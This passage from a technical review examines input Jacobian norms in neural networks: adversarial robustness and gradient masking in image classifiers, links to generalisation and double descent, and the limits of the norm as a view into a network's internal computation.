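Hoffman and colleagues tested the networks with random pixel noise and two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, keeping the change to each pixel within a set limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. On MNIST, the penalised networks were more accurate under all three than networks with other regularisers or none. The team also tested ResNet18 on ImageNet, with one run per penalty strength. The penalty helped against the attacks but made no visible difference under random noise, perhaps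 because the network already tolerated noise well.

The norm fell about 30-fold in both networks, but robustness improved much less. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that the penalty can typically double the distance to a misclassification without much loss of clean accuracy. Smaller logits probably account for part of the difference, because scaling all logits down by the same factor lowers the norm without moving the decision boundary.

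### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network's own training images as it learns and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. For very small changes, this is nearly the same as a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider training on equal parts clean and attacked images. To first order, an attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss $\mathcal L$ by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|$, so

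$$\tfrac12\big[\mathcal L(x)+\mathcal L(x+\delta)\big]\approx\mathcal L(x)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\| .$$

The norm is the L1 norm if the attack has a per-pixel limit. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient penalties and adversarial training gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. The test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range.

A Jacobian penalty and adversarial training perform differently under larger attacks. *Likelihood Landscapes* (Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, compared them at roughly similar clean accuracy. Each entry gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 (3.1% of the range) on CIFAR-10 and 25/255 on Fashion-MNIST.

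| Data and network | No defence | Jacobian penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 91.5% / 1.7% | 86.1% / 18.3% | 85.9% / 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.7% / 0.1% | 82.3% / 14.7% | 85.3% / 57.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 91.5% / 0.0% | 88.8% / 34.7% | 89.4% / 62.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet18 | 93.8% / 0.1% | 91.0% / 45.4% | 91.6% / 65.2% |

The penalty helped every time, but adversarial training helped much more. This qualifies Hoffman and colleagues' earlier finding that the penalty alone beat adversarial training on MNIST. Their adversarial training used one-step attacks that changed a pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, whereas the PGD attack in the test could change a pixel by up to 0.125.

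Lin and colleagues also plotted how a measure computed from the logits changed around test images. The penalty flattened it well in random directions, but in the direction of an attack it did so much less than adversarial training. This is consistent with the Frobenius norm measuring sensitivity in all directions, including those no attacker would use.

The activation function also explains some of the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient in a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

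| Training | Clean | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, using about 60% of the computation. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a ResNet50 with ReLU, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy barely improved. Replacing ReLU with the smooth function GELU brought the results close to those of adversarial training. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image describes only the linear region that contains the image, and a neighbouring region can be much steeper. Lin and colleagues included ReLU networks in their tests, so their results may understate what a penalty can do in a smooth network.

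*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) suggests that smoothness helps only up to a point. Yu and colleagues varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. That maximum is 0.5 for standard Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, while ReLU's corner is infinitely sharp. They trained each setting once, so the edges of this range are uncertain. They attribute the peak to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and did not measure curvature with respect to the input.

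### Tiny gradients without robustness

Most attacks follow a gradient, so a network can seem robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker. A saturated softmax is enough to cause this problem, called gradient masking. With two classes, the loss gradient with respect to the input has length $(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\|$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. This length shrinks toward zero as confidence in the correct class grows, even if the decision boundary is close to the input.

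Rounding can even turn the gradient in a useless direction. Take the earlier case in which the small network's output weights are ten times as large and its logits at $(1,2)$ are 40 and 20. The loss gradient is

$$(p_1-1)\,\nabla z_1+p_2\,\nabla z_2 ,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits, with gradients $(20,10)$ and $(0,10)$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities. The probability of class 2 is about $2\times10^{-9}$. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $p_1$ rounds to exactly 1 and the first term vanishes. What remains points along $x_2$, which moves both logits equally, so an attack that follows it never reaches the boundary. The boundary is still 1 away, and an attack that follows the margin's gradient, $(20,0)$, finds it immediately.

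This weakness affects defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100 before the softmax. Without the division, the softmax saturates. Hoffman and colleagues found that the network then appeared robust to gradient attacks but was fragile when the attack restored the division.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' measurements appear to include another case. A ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary ResNet50 failed on 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images, or about 25. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients had given no protection.

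Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. When a defence included a step without a usable derivative, such as an irregular clean-up of the image, the attack ran the network normally and replaced only that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. When a defence added randomness, the attack averaged gradients over many random draws. Adversarial training did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel.

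Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs.

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. It should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
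- Raising the limit on the change doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

A defence can pass all five checks and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise to the weights. On 100 ImageNet classes with a limit of 4/255, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet50 under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 noise draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without the defence.

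The most direct way to check whether a saturated softmax is masking the gradient is to compare the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the margin. If the loss gradient is near zero and the margin gradient is not, the loss gradient is small because of the softmax. AutoAttack includes an attack on a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor. It also includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites this as a reason why masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results.

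### When the slope changes on the way

A correctly computed gradient can also give a poor estimate of robustness, because it describes the margin only near the input. Suppose the margin at distance $r$ along some direction is $m-gr-\tfrac12\kappa r^2$, where $g$ is the slope at the input and $\kappa$ is the curvature. With $m=2$, $g=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$, the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is 20, but the margin reaches zero at 1.9. The first-order estimate is reliable only if $\kappa m$ is much smaller than $g^2$.

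In a ReLU network, the slope changes only at the borders between regions. At $(3,2.9)$, the small network's margin is 5.9 and its gradient is $(1,1)$, so the first-order distance is 4.17. Moving left by just over 0.1 switches off neuron 3 and doubles the slope in that direction, so the margin reaches zero after a total move of 3.

How much this matters depends on the size of the attack. With changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient norm almost determined a network's vulnerability, however they had trained it. In the Swin results, the gradient penalty trailed adversarial training by 0.4 percentage points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The widening gap is consistent with the gradient at the clean image becoming less informative farther from that image. But the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255, which may have made it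 less effective against smaller attacks.

Training on one-step attacks can fail completely for the same reason, since a single step relies on the slope staying constant. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports such a failure on CIFAR-10. With one-step training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.6% at 4/255 but 0.0% at 8/255, where clean accuracy was still 84.9%. The paper's own training method avoided this failure, but its accuracy at 8/255 was 51.3% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. The five-step attack that Lin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 therefore probably overstates robustness too.

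One can detect curvature by comparing the predicted change in the margin, $\nabla m\cdot\delta$, with the actual change at the size of the attack, and by recomputing the gradient at several points along the way. An attack should also start from several random points and take enough steps that further steps no longer lower accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) draws on a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which also includes proving that attacks have converged, using varied attacks, and designing attacks for the particular defence.

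A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a certificate gives a lower bound. A failed attack does not prove robustness. At $(3,2.9)$, the margin's Lipschitz constant of 2 certifies a distance of 2.95, and an attack that moves left reaches a tie at a distance of 3. The true distance lies between these values, which rules out the first-order estimate of 4.17.

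## The link to generalisation

A classifier generalises well if it is about as accurate on new images as on its training images. Low sensitivity should help, because a classifier with low sensitivity gives nearly the same output for a training image and a new image that differs slightly from it. To test this, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared each network's Jacobian norm with its generalisation gap, the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy.

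### Comparing thousands of trained networks

The networks had 2 to 65 layers and 1 to 65,536 neurons per layer. They also differed in activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the size of the starting weights. Novak and colleagues kept only the 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. For a network with 100% training accuracy, the generalisation gap is the error rate on the test set.

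For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian over the test images, which requires no labels. Networks with higher norms had larger generalisation gaps on every data set. The paper shows this in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficient. Training loss was a much poorer guide to generalisation, since the network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some that generalised worse. The number of borders between linear regions near the data also failed to predict generalisation across network sizes, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch.

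Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. In all four comparisons, the setting with the smaller generalisation gap had the lower input Jacobian norm.

- **True or random labels.** Networks trained on random labels had higher norms. This is a weak test, because such a network can only guess on new images, so its gap is about 90 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Any measure that detects memorisation would pass.
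- **Data augmentation.** Shifting and flipping the training images lowered both the norm and the gap. Few of these networks reached 100% training accuracy on the original images, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement. They checked that augmentation always raised test accuracy, which rules out lower training accuracy as the only reason for the smaller gap.
- **Activation function.** ReLU networks tended to have lower norms than networks with HardSigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1. One might have expected the opposite, since ReLU's output has no upper limit.
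- **Small or full batches.** Networks trained on small batches had lower norms than networks trained on all 50,000 images at once. But the full-batch networks used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, so the comparison does not isolate batch size.

Confidence may explain part of the overall correlation. The softmax shrinks the probability Jacobian wherever the network is confident, so a network that is unsure about many test images has a high average norm, and it probably also misclassifies more of them. Novak and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well, as one would expect if confidence contributes to the correlation. They did not test whether average confidence alone predicts the gap as well as the probability Jacobian's norm does.

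### From the norm to the loss at one input

Novak and colleagues explain the link by relating the probability Jacobian at an input to the cross-entropy loss there. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_y=p_y\Big[(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y-\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\nabla z_j\Big].$$

The squared length of the bracket contains the squared length of each logit gradient and also cross terms, which are the products of different logits' gradients. The paper drops the cross terms, although it writes the result as an equality:

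$$\|\nabla p_y\|^2\approx p_y^2\Big[(1-p_y)^2\|\nabla z_y\|^2+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2\|\nabla z_j\|^2\Big].$$

It then assumes that every logit gradient has about the same squared length, $M$, at every input. With $C$ classes, the other probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so the sum of their squares lies between $(1-p_y)^2/(C-1)$ and $(1-p_y)^2$. Writing the loss as $\ell=-\log p_y$ gives

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}M}\;e^{-\ell}(1-e^{-\ell})\;\lesssim\;\|\nabla p_y\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{2M}\;e^{-\ell}(1-e^{-\ell}).$$

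Novak and colleagues justify assuming equal lengths by citing infinitely wide networks, whose logits behave like independent random functions. Independent gradients in many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, which would make the cross terms small. But a trained network's logit gradients can point in similar directions. If they all have the same length and the cosine of the angle between any two is $c$, the exact squared norm is $1-c$ times the approximation. At $c=0.9$, the formula overstates the norm about threefold. For the small network at $(1,2)$, it gives a gradient norm of 0.257 for class 1's probability, while the true value is 0.210. Even so, the measured norms closely followed the predicted curves on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

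The factor $e^{-\ell}(1-e^{-\ell})$ is largest when the correct class has a probability of one half. It approaches zero when the network is almost certain of either the correct class or a wrong one. The norm of the full Jacobian behaves the same way because it doesn't depend on the label. At $(1,2)$, the small network gives class 1 a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if class 1 is correct and 2.13 if class 2 is, but the probability norm is 0.297 in both cases.

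With ten classes and 99.9% confidence, the norm is about $0.00115\sqrt M$ whether the prediction is right or wrong. The paper's approximation for the full norm fails for confident errors because it divides the remaining probability evenly among the incorrect classes. It would give about $0.31\sqrt M$, which is 270 times too high.

The measurements confirmed that confident errors can have tiny norms. Some misclassified test images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. A low norm is therefore no reason to trust a prediction, even though a high norm is a reason to doubt one. The average norm can predict the error rate only if the network's confident predictions are usually right.

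### What the bounds guarantee

A correlation across trained networks does not limit how large the generalisation gap can be, so some researchers have tried to prove a bound. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) assume that the network classifies every training example correctly and that each example is more than a distance $r$ from the decision boundary. They cover the possible inputs with balls of radius $r/2$ and divide each ball into one cell per class label. Two inputs in the same ball are at most $r$ apart, so the network correctly classifies any new example that shares a cell with a training example, and it can make errors only in cells without one.

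With $K$ cells and $N$ training examples, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The Jacobian enters through $r$. As the previous section showed, an example with logit margin $m$ is at least $m/(\sqrt2\,G)$ from the boundary if the logit Jacobian's spectral norm is at most $G$ throughout the area around it. A smaller Jacobian with the same margins means larger balls and fewer cells. The bound does not depend directly on the network's depth or width, which was an advance on earlier bounds that grew with one or the other.

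However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For data with $k$ such directions, Sokolić and colleagues use $K=C\,(2c/r)^k$, where $c$ depends on the extent and shape of the data. With 50,000 images in ten classes, $k=20$, and the very favourable assumption that $r$ is as large as $c$, there are about 10 million cells and the bound is 17, although the gap can never exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 1.45 billion images. At realistic dataset sizes, the bound is therefore useful only as a reason to think that increasing the distance to the boundary should help.

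Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, replace this worst-case distance with an average. Their theorem limits the error rate to

$$\widehat R_\gamma+\frac{36\sqrt{\pi C}}{\gamma N}\Big(a+\sqrt{\frac{g\rho}{\delta}}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Here $\widehat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a logit margin of at most $\gamma$, and $a$ bounds the size of the average output. The constant $g$ bounds the geometric complexity, which is averaged here over the whole data distribution instead of the training inputs.

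The constant $\rho$ comes from assuming that the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any function is at most $\rho$ times its mean squared slope, so a function with small slopes cannot vary much. The assumption fails if the data form separate clusters, because a function can be flat on each cluster and still take different values on different ones. Munn and colleagues argue that image data are connected, since one image can usually morph smoothly into another. But if the connection is thin, $\rho$ is very large. It is 1 for a standard Gaussian cluster, but at least 70,000 for an equal mixture of two such clusters whose centres are 10 apart.

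Munn and colleagues leave open whether the bound is small enough to be informative. More seriously, the theorem cannot be true as stated. Suppose the labels of 10,000 training examples are coin flips, and a function is almost zero except for a narrow bump around each training input, pointing up or down to match the label. In $d$ dimensions, a bump of radius $r$ has a slope of about $1/r$ on a share of the space proportional to $r^d$, so it adds about $r^{d-2}$ to the mean squared slope. With three or more dimensions, narrowing the bumps brings the geometric complexity as close to zero as desired without reducing any training margin. At $\delta=0.05$, the theorem would then guarantee an error rate of about 4% on labels that nobody can predict correctly more than half the time. The proof fails because it covers the range of a single output instead of the possible combinations of outputs across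 the training set.

The measurements do not depend on the theorem. As ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its geometric complexity and generalisation gap rose together, with both true and random labels. This is modest support for a link, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

### Width and label noise

Widening a network can first raise and then lower its test error. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which the network can fit all its training data. Researchers call this double descent because the error often also falls before it rises.

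Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and found that the largest Jacobian norm on the training images, the mean Jacobian norm and the product of the layers' spectral norms all peaked along with the test loss. They saw similar patterns in fully connected networks and vision transformers, and with squared error.

*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) independently reports the same peak. They measured the root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training images for convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels randomised. They used no weight decay or batch normalisation, so neither could have caused the fall in the norm beyond the threshold. They report similar results for vision transformers and for machine translation.

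One plausible explanation, which Novak and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that a network just wide enough to fit the data has few ways of doing so, most of them steep, while a wider network has many, including smoother ones. Khromov and Singh connect the norm to test loss through the variance in outputs across networks trained from different random seeds. They prove that a low Lipschitz constant limits this variance, and the measured variance followed the bound's shape as width changed. Because this is only an upper bound, a high constant need not produce high variance.

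As label noise increases, the norm also rises while the network can memorise the shuffled labels, then falls as the network moves toward a flat function. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, the norm peaked at higher noise levels in wider networks, and very wide networks fit even fully random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

A low Jacobian norm can mean that a network has learned a smooth, accurate function or that it has failed to fit its data, and the generalisation gap does not separate the two cases. For example, a ten-class classifier that gives every image the same label has a norm of zero and about 10% accuracy on both training and test images, so its gap is also zero. Novak and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by excluding networks that did not fit the training set, so their correlation applies only to networks that fit their data.

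### Does lowering the norm improve generalisation?

The Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap could be correlated because something else, such as width or clean labels, affects both. Testing for a causal effect requires changing the norm directly. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) does this by adding different penalties to the training loss. The experiments trained small convolutional networks on 2,000 MNIST images and averaged ten runs, each with a different random training set.

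| Squared quantity penalised | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.39% |
| Norm of the probability Jacobian | 97.63% |
| Norm of the logit Jacobian | 97.76% |
| Random projection of the logit Jacobian | 97.79% |
| Gradient of the loss | 97.89% |

Penalising the logit Jacobian worked slightly better than penalising the probability Jacobian, whereas Novak and colleagues found that the probability Jacobian was the better predictor of test error. These results can both hold because Novak and colleagues measured the norm on test images, where it reflects the network's uncertainty, while a penalty acts on training images. A network that fits its training data is confident on those images, so its probability Jacobian is already tiny. At 99.9% confidence with ten classes, its squared norm is about seven million times smaller than that of the logit Jacobian, so penalising it has almost no effect.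 The network can also lower this penalty by scaling up its logits, which raises the norm of the logit Jacobian.

The experiment is only weak evidence that the logit penalty is better than the probability penalty. The 0.13-point difference between the exact versions of the two penalties was not statistically significant. Only the random projection of the logit Jacobian did significantly better than the probability penalty, by 0.16 points. However, the probability penalty also did worse than the alternatives at other training set sizes.

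Varga and colleagues tried no strength above 1 for the probability penalty, which may also have put it at a disadvantage. The penalty on the loss gradient fades with confidence in the same way, yet it gave the highest accuracy in the table, at a strength of 50. Novak and colleagues' approximations put the two squared quantities within about 20% of each other for confident, correct predictions, so the probability penalty probably needed a similar strength.

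The logit penalty helped most when training data were scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the random-projection version raised a residual network's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. With the full training set and data augmentation, the baseline reached 93.71% and the best network with a logit penalty reached 93.74%, with one run per setting. Penalising the loss gradient instead raised accuracy to 94.14%. Hoffman and colleagues' penalty, described in the previous section, cut the logit norm about 30-fold on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but changed clean accuracy by less than two percentage points.

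A 30-fold cut in the logit norm should have improved generalisation more if a high norm were itself a major cause of poor generalisation. One reason it did not is that scaling down the logits lowers the norm without changing any prediction, and so leaves the generalisation gap unchanged. Penalties probably help when they smooth the decision boundary, and the raw norm measures that smoothness only indirectly.

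### When the correct function is steep

The link between low sensitivity and good generalisation depends on the task. Novak and colleagues attribute it to a property of natural images, which usually keep their class when the pixels change slightly. They warn against extending their results to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to prefer insensitive functions.

Varga and colleagues trained networks on 100 noisy points from a steep function, $\sin(5x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The root mean square slope of this curve is about 3.4, so a network that fits it well must have about the same slope. A well-chosen penalty on the slope cut the test error tenfold because it stopped the network from fitting the noise. But the strongest penalty also flattened the learned curve, which made the error about 120 times as large as with no penalty. The best Jacobian norm in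 this test is therefore the one that matches the true function.

Varga and colleagues also used this experiment to address an objection to penalising the Jacobian only at training inputs, which is that a network could be flat at each training point and jump between them. To check that their network could represent such a function, they added a copy of each training point, shifted by 0.001 and with the same target value, and the network fit both the originals and the copies. But when they used the ordinary training set with the slope penalty, gradient descent found curves that were smooth everywhere.

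Other kinds of model can have small average slopes but fit poorly between the training points. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) studies regression with sums of products of one-dimensional spline curves, one curve per input coordinate. A product of many factors smaller than one is tiny, so such a model can be almost zero over most of the input space and rise only near the training points. It can fit every training point while its squared slope, averaged over the whole input space, is exponentially small. This is the same kind of function as the narrow bumps that contradict the geometric complexity theorem.

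Penalising the average slope over the whole space is therefore ineffective for these models. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos instead penalise the squared slope within a small cube around each training point, so narrow bumps there raise the penalty. This consistently helped the spline models but helped neural networks less.

For some tasks, even a perfect model must be sensitive almost everywhere. For example, changing any digit in a string of zeros and ones changes whether the string contains an even number of ones, so a network that accurately classifies these strings has to respond strongly to every digit. The least sensitive network ignores its input and is right half the time. Its generalisation gap is also close to zero, so a small gap and a low norm together don't show that a network has learned the task.

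## What the norm can and cannot show about a network's computation

If a network's Jacobian norm is the same before and after a stretch of training, that does not by itself show that the network's computation is intact. "Intact" could mean that the network still gives the same output for every input, that its hidden neurons still respond to the same features (properties of the input), or that it still goes through the same causal steps, computing the same intermediate results and using them to reach its output.

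Two networks can compute the same function in different steps. One might compute $(a+b)c$ by adding first, while another computes $ac+bc$. For $a=4$, $b=17$ and $c=2$, both output 42, but the intermediate result is 21 in the first network and 8 and 34 in the second. Because the outputs agree for all inputs, so do the derivatives. At this input, both networks have the input-to-output Jacobian $(2,2,21)$, with a norm of 21.2. A researcher therefore can't tell the networks apart by measuring that Jacobian, however many inputs they try.

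### The same norm in a different network

A network's function can change while its Jacobian norm stays the same. Swapping the two rows of the small network's output matrix $W_2$ changes the logits at $(1,2)$ from $(4,2)$ to $(2,4)$, and the network now predicts class 2 wherever it used to predict class 1, and vice versa. The swap only exchanges the rows of the Jacobian, which leaves its singular values unchanged, so the norm, every version of the effective rank and the Lipschitz constant also stay the same. Adding a bias of 10 to logit 2 of the original network changes the prediction at $(1,2)$ to class 2 but leaves the Jacobian itself unchanged at every input.

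A rotation of the hidden layer changes what each unit does. In the small network, replace the first two hidden activations by

$$a=\frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt2}$$

after the ReLU. Rotations preserve lengths, so the norm of the hidden Jacobian stays at 2.24. If the output weights undo the rotation, the function stays the same as well. But $h_1$ responded only to $x_1$ and $h_2$ only to $x_2$, whereas $a$ and $b$ both respond to both inputs. Setting single units to zero at $(1,2)$ also has different effects.

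| Unit set to zero | Logits |
|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) |
| $h_1$ | (2, 2) |
| $h_2$ | (2, 0) |
| $a$ | (0, 0) |
| $b$ | (4, 2) |

The rotated layer contains the same information in different coordinates, so a claim about the layer as a whole can still hold even though claims about individual neurons no longer do.

A random network can be given any Jacobian norm by scaling its weights. The layer-by-layer formula gives a logit norm of about 4.5 for an untrained ReLU network with ten logits and $s=2$. Multiplying the output weights by 7.4 raises the norm to 32.9, the average that Hoffman and colleagues measured in a trained MNIST classifier. This scaling does not change the network's predictions, which are no better than chance.

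### A different norm in the same network

The norm can also change without any meaningful change in the network's computation. If we multiply $W_1$ by 10 and divide $W_2$ by 10, every hidden activation becomes ten times as large, and the norm of the hidden Jacobian rises from 2.24 to 22.4. The output weights cancel the increase, so the logits and their Jacobian stay the same at every input. Each neuron still responds to the same features, and setting it to zero still has the same effect on the logits.

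We can also rescale each neuron by a different factor. Suppose we halve neuron 1's incoming weights and double its outgoing weights, then do the opposite for neuron 2. At $(1,2)$, their controllabilities change from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4, so neuron 2 is now easier to move than neuron 1. The function and the hidden norm don't change.

The size of the input matters too. Suppose a network begins by dividing its input by the input's length, so that $f(cx)=f(x)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

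$$c\,J(cx)=J(x).$$

If a network first normalises away the scale of its input, doubling the input halves the Jacobian but leaves every later activation unchanged. In a transformer, embeddings with larger norms can have a similar but weaker effect, because each block normalises its input while the residual stream also carries the unnormalised embedding past the block.

### Flat at the data, dependent on the input

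The function $\tanh(20x)$ is almost exactly $-1$ at $x=-1$ and $1$ at $x=1$. Its slope at both points is about $3\times10^{-16}$, which a computer would normally round to zero. If these were the only two training examples, the function would appear from the measured norm to ignore its input, even though the input alone determines its output. Almost all of the change in the function occurs near $x=0$, where its slope reaches 20.

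*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes integrated gradients, a method that addresses this problem. The method averages the gradient along the line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies each entry by the change in that coordinate. For $\tanh(20x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the result is 1, the full change in the output.

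### What the norm does show

If the norm is non-zero, some small change to the input alters the layer or output being measured. If the norm is zero, no small change has a first-order effect at that input, as at $(-2,-1)$ in the small network.

The norm can also locate dead or saturated layers. In a chain of layers without residual connections, a zero Jacobian at one hidden layer makes every later Jacobian zero, because each later Jacobian includes the earlier one as a factor. Measuring the norm at each layer therefore shows where the response to the input stops. If it stops at the same layer for all sampled inputs, that layer is dead on the data. A sharp drop at a tanh layer suggests saturation, which the average slope of its neurons can confirm.

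Comparing checkpoints works if the comparison controls for scale. One option is the relative sensitivity

$$\frac{\|J\|_F\,\|x\|}{\|h\|},$$

where $h$ is the vector of hidden activations. For the small network at $(1,2)$ this is 1.77, both before and after the tenfold rescaling. It also stays the same when a network ignores the length of its input. A large constant in the activations would make the ratio misleadingly small, so it is better to measure the typical distance of inputs and activations from their averages over the data. If neurons can have separate scale factors, each row of the Jacobian needs dividing by the spread of its own neuron.

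### Hankel modes

Methods that keep more of the Jacobian than its norm might say more about the network's internal structure. Moon combines controllability and observability to rank both neurons and directions in the hidden layers. The method stacks all hidden activations into one vector. The matrix $B$ contains their derivatives with respect to the input, and $C$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the last hidden layer, with zeros for earlier layers. Moon then computes

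$$M=BB^\top C^\top C .$$

The matrix's eigenvectors are the modes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values, a term from control engineering. A neuron's importance is the sum of its squared entries in the modes, each weighted by that mode's Hankel singular value.

In Moon's GELU network from the first section, the Hankel values at $(0.3,-0.2)$ were 0.198 and 0.003, so one mode accounted for nearly all of the response. At the saturated input $(-2,-2)$, Moon reports a largest value of 0.060, but calculating it from the printed weights gives about 0.033.

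The Hankel values contain no information about the hidden layers beyond what the input-to-output Jacobian provides. The non-zero eigenvalues of $BB^\top C^\top C$ equal those of $(CB)^\top CB$, and $CB$ is the input-to-output Jacobian, so the Hankel values are the Jacobian's singular values. For the small network at $(1,2)$ they are 2.29 and 0.87, as in the first section.

The modes describe hidden neurons, but they depend on how those neurons are scaled. In the small network, the importance scores of neurons 1 and 2 are 2.62 and 0.55. After the rescaling that halves one neuron and doubles the other, the scores are 0.98 and 2.18. The ranking reverses even though the network computes the same function in the same steps.

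The ranking has a further problem in earlier layers. Moon's single-input network has only one mode, which is proportional to $B$, so the scores rank neurons only by controllability. The top neuron is in the first hidden layer, where $C$ is zero, and it would score highly even if the next layer gave its output zero weight. Moon proposes the scores as a guide to pruning but did not test them by removing neurons or compare a trained network with a random one.

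### Jacobians between learned features

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random networks in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied the MLP blocks of the Pythia language models, the parts that process each token separately. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a block's input and another on its output, each with a large dictionary of learned features, and differentiated the output features with respect to the input features. Each entry of this Jacobian measures how strongly one input feature affects one output feature.

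They wanted each output feature to depend on few input features, so they added a penalty on the size of the entries:

$$\text{reconstruction errors}+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

where $k$ is the number of features active at once. With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only 32 features are active on each side, and the method sets the derivatives for inactive features to zero, so at most 1,024 entries matter. A formula derived by hand computes them with three matrix multiplications. Training the pair took 72 minutes on the smallest model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

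The penalty made the Jacobian much sparser, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality. The features' automated interpretability scores hardly changed. One of the strongest connections in the 410-million-parameter model links two features that are both active on tokens such as "didn" and "isn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction.

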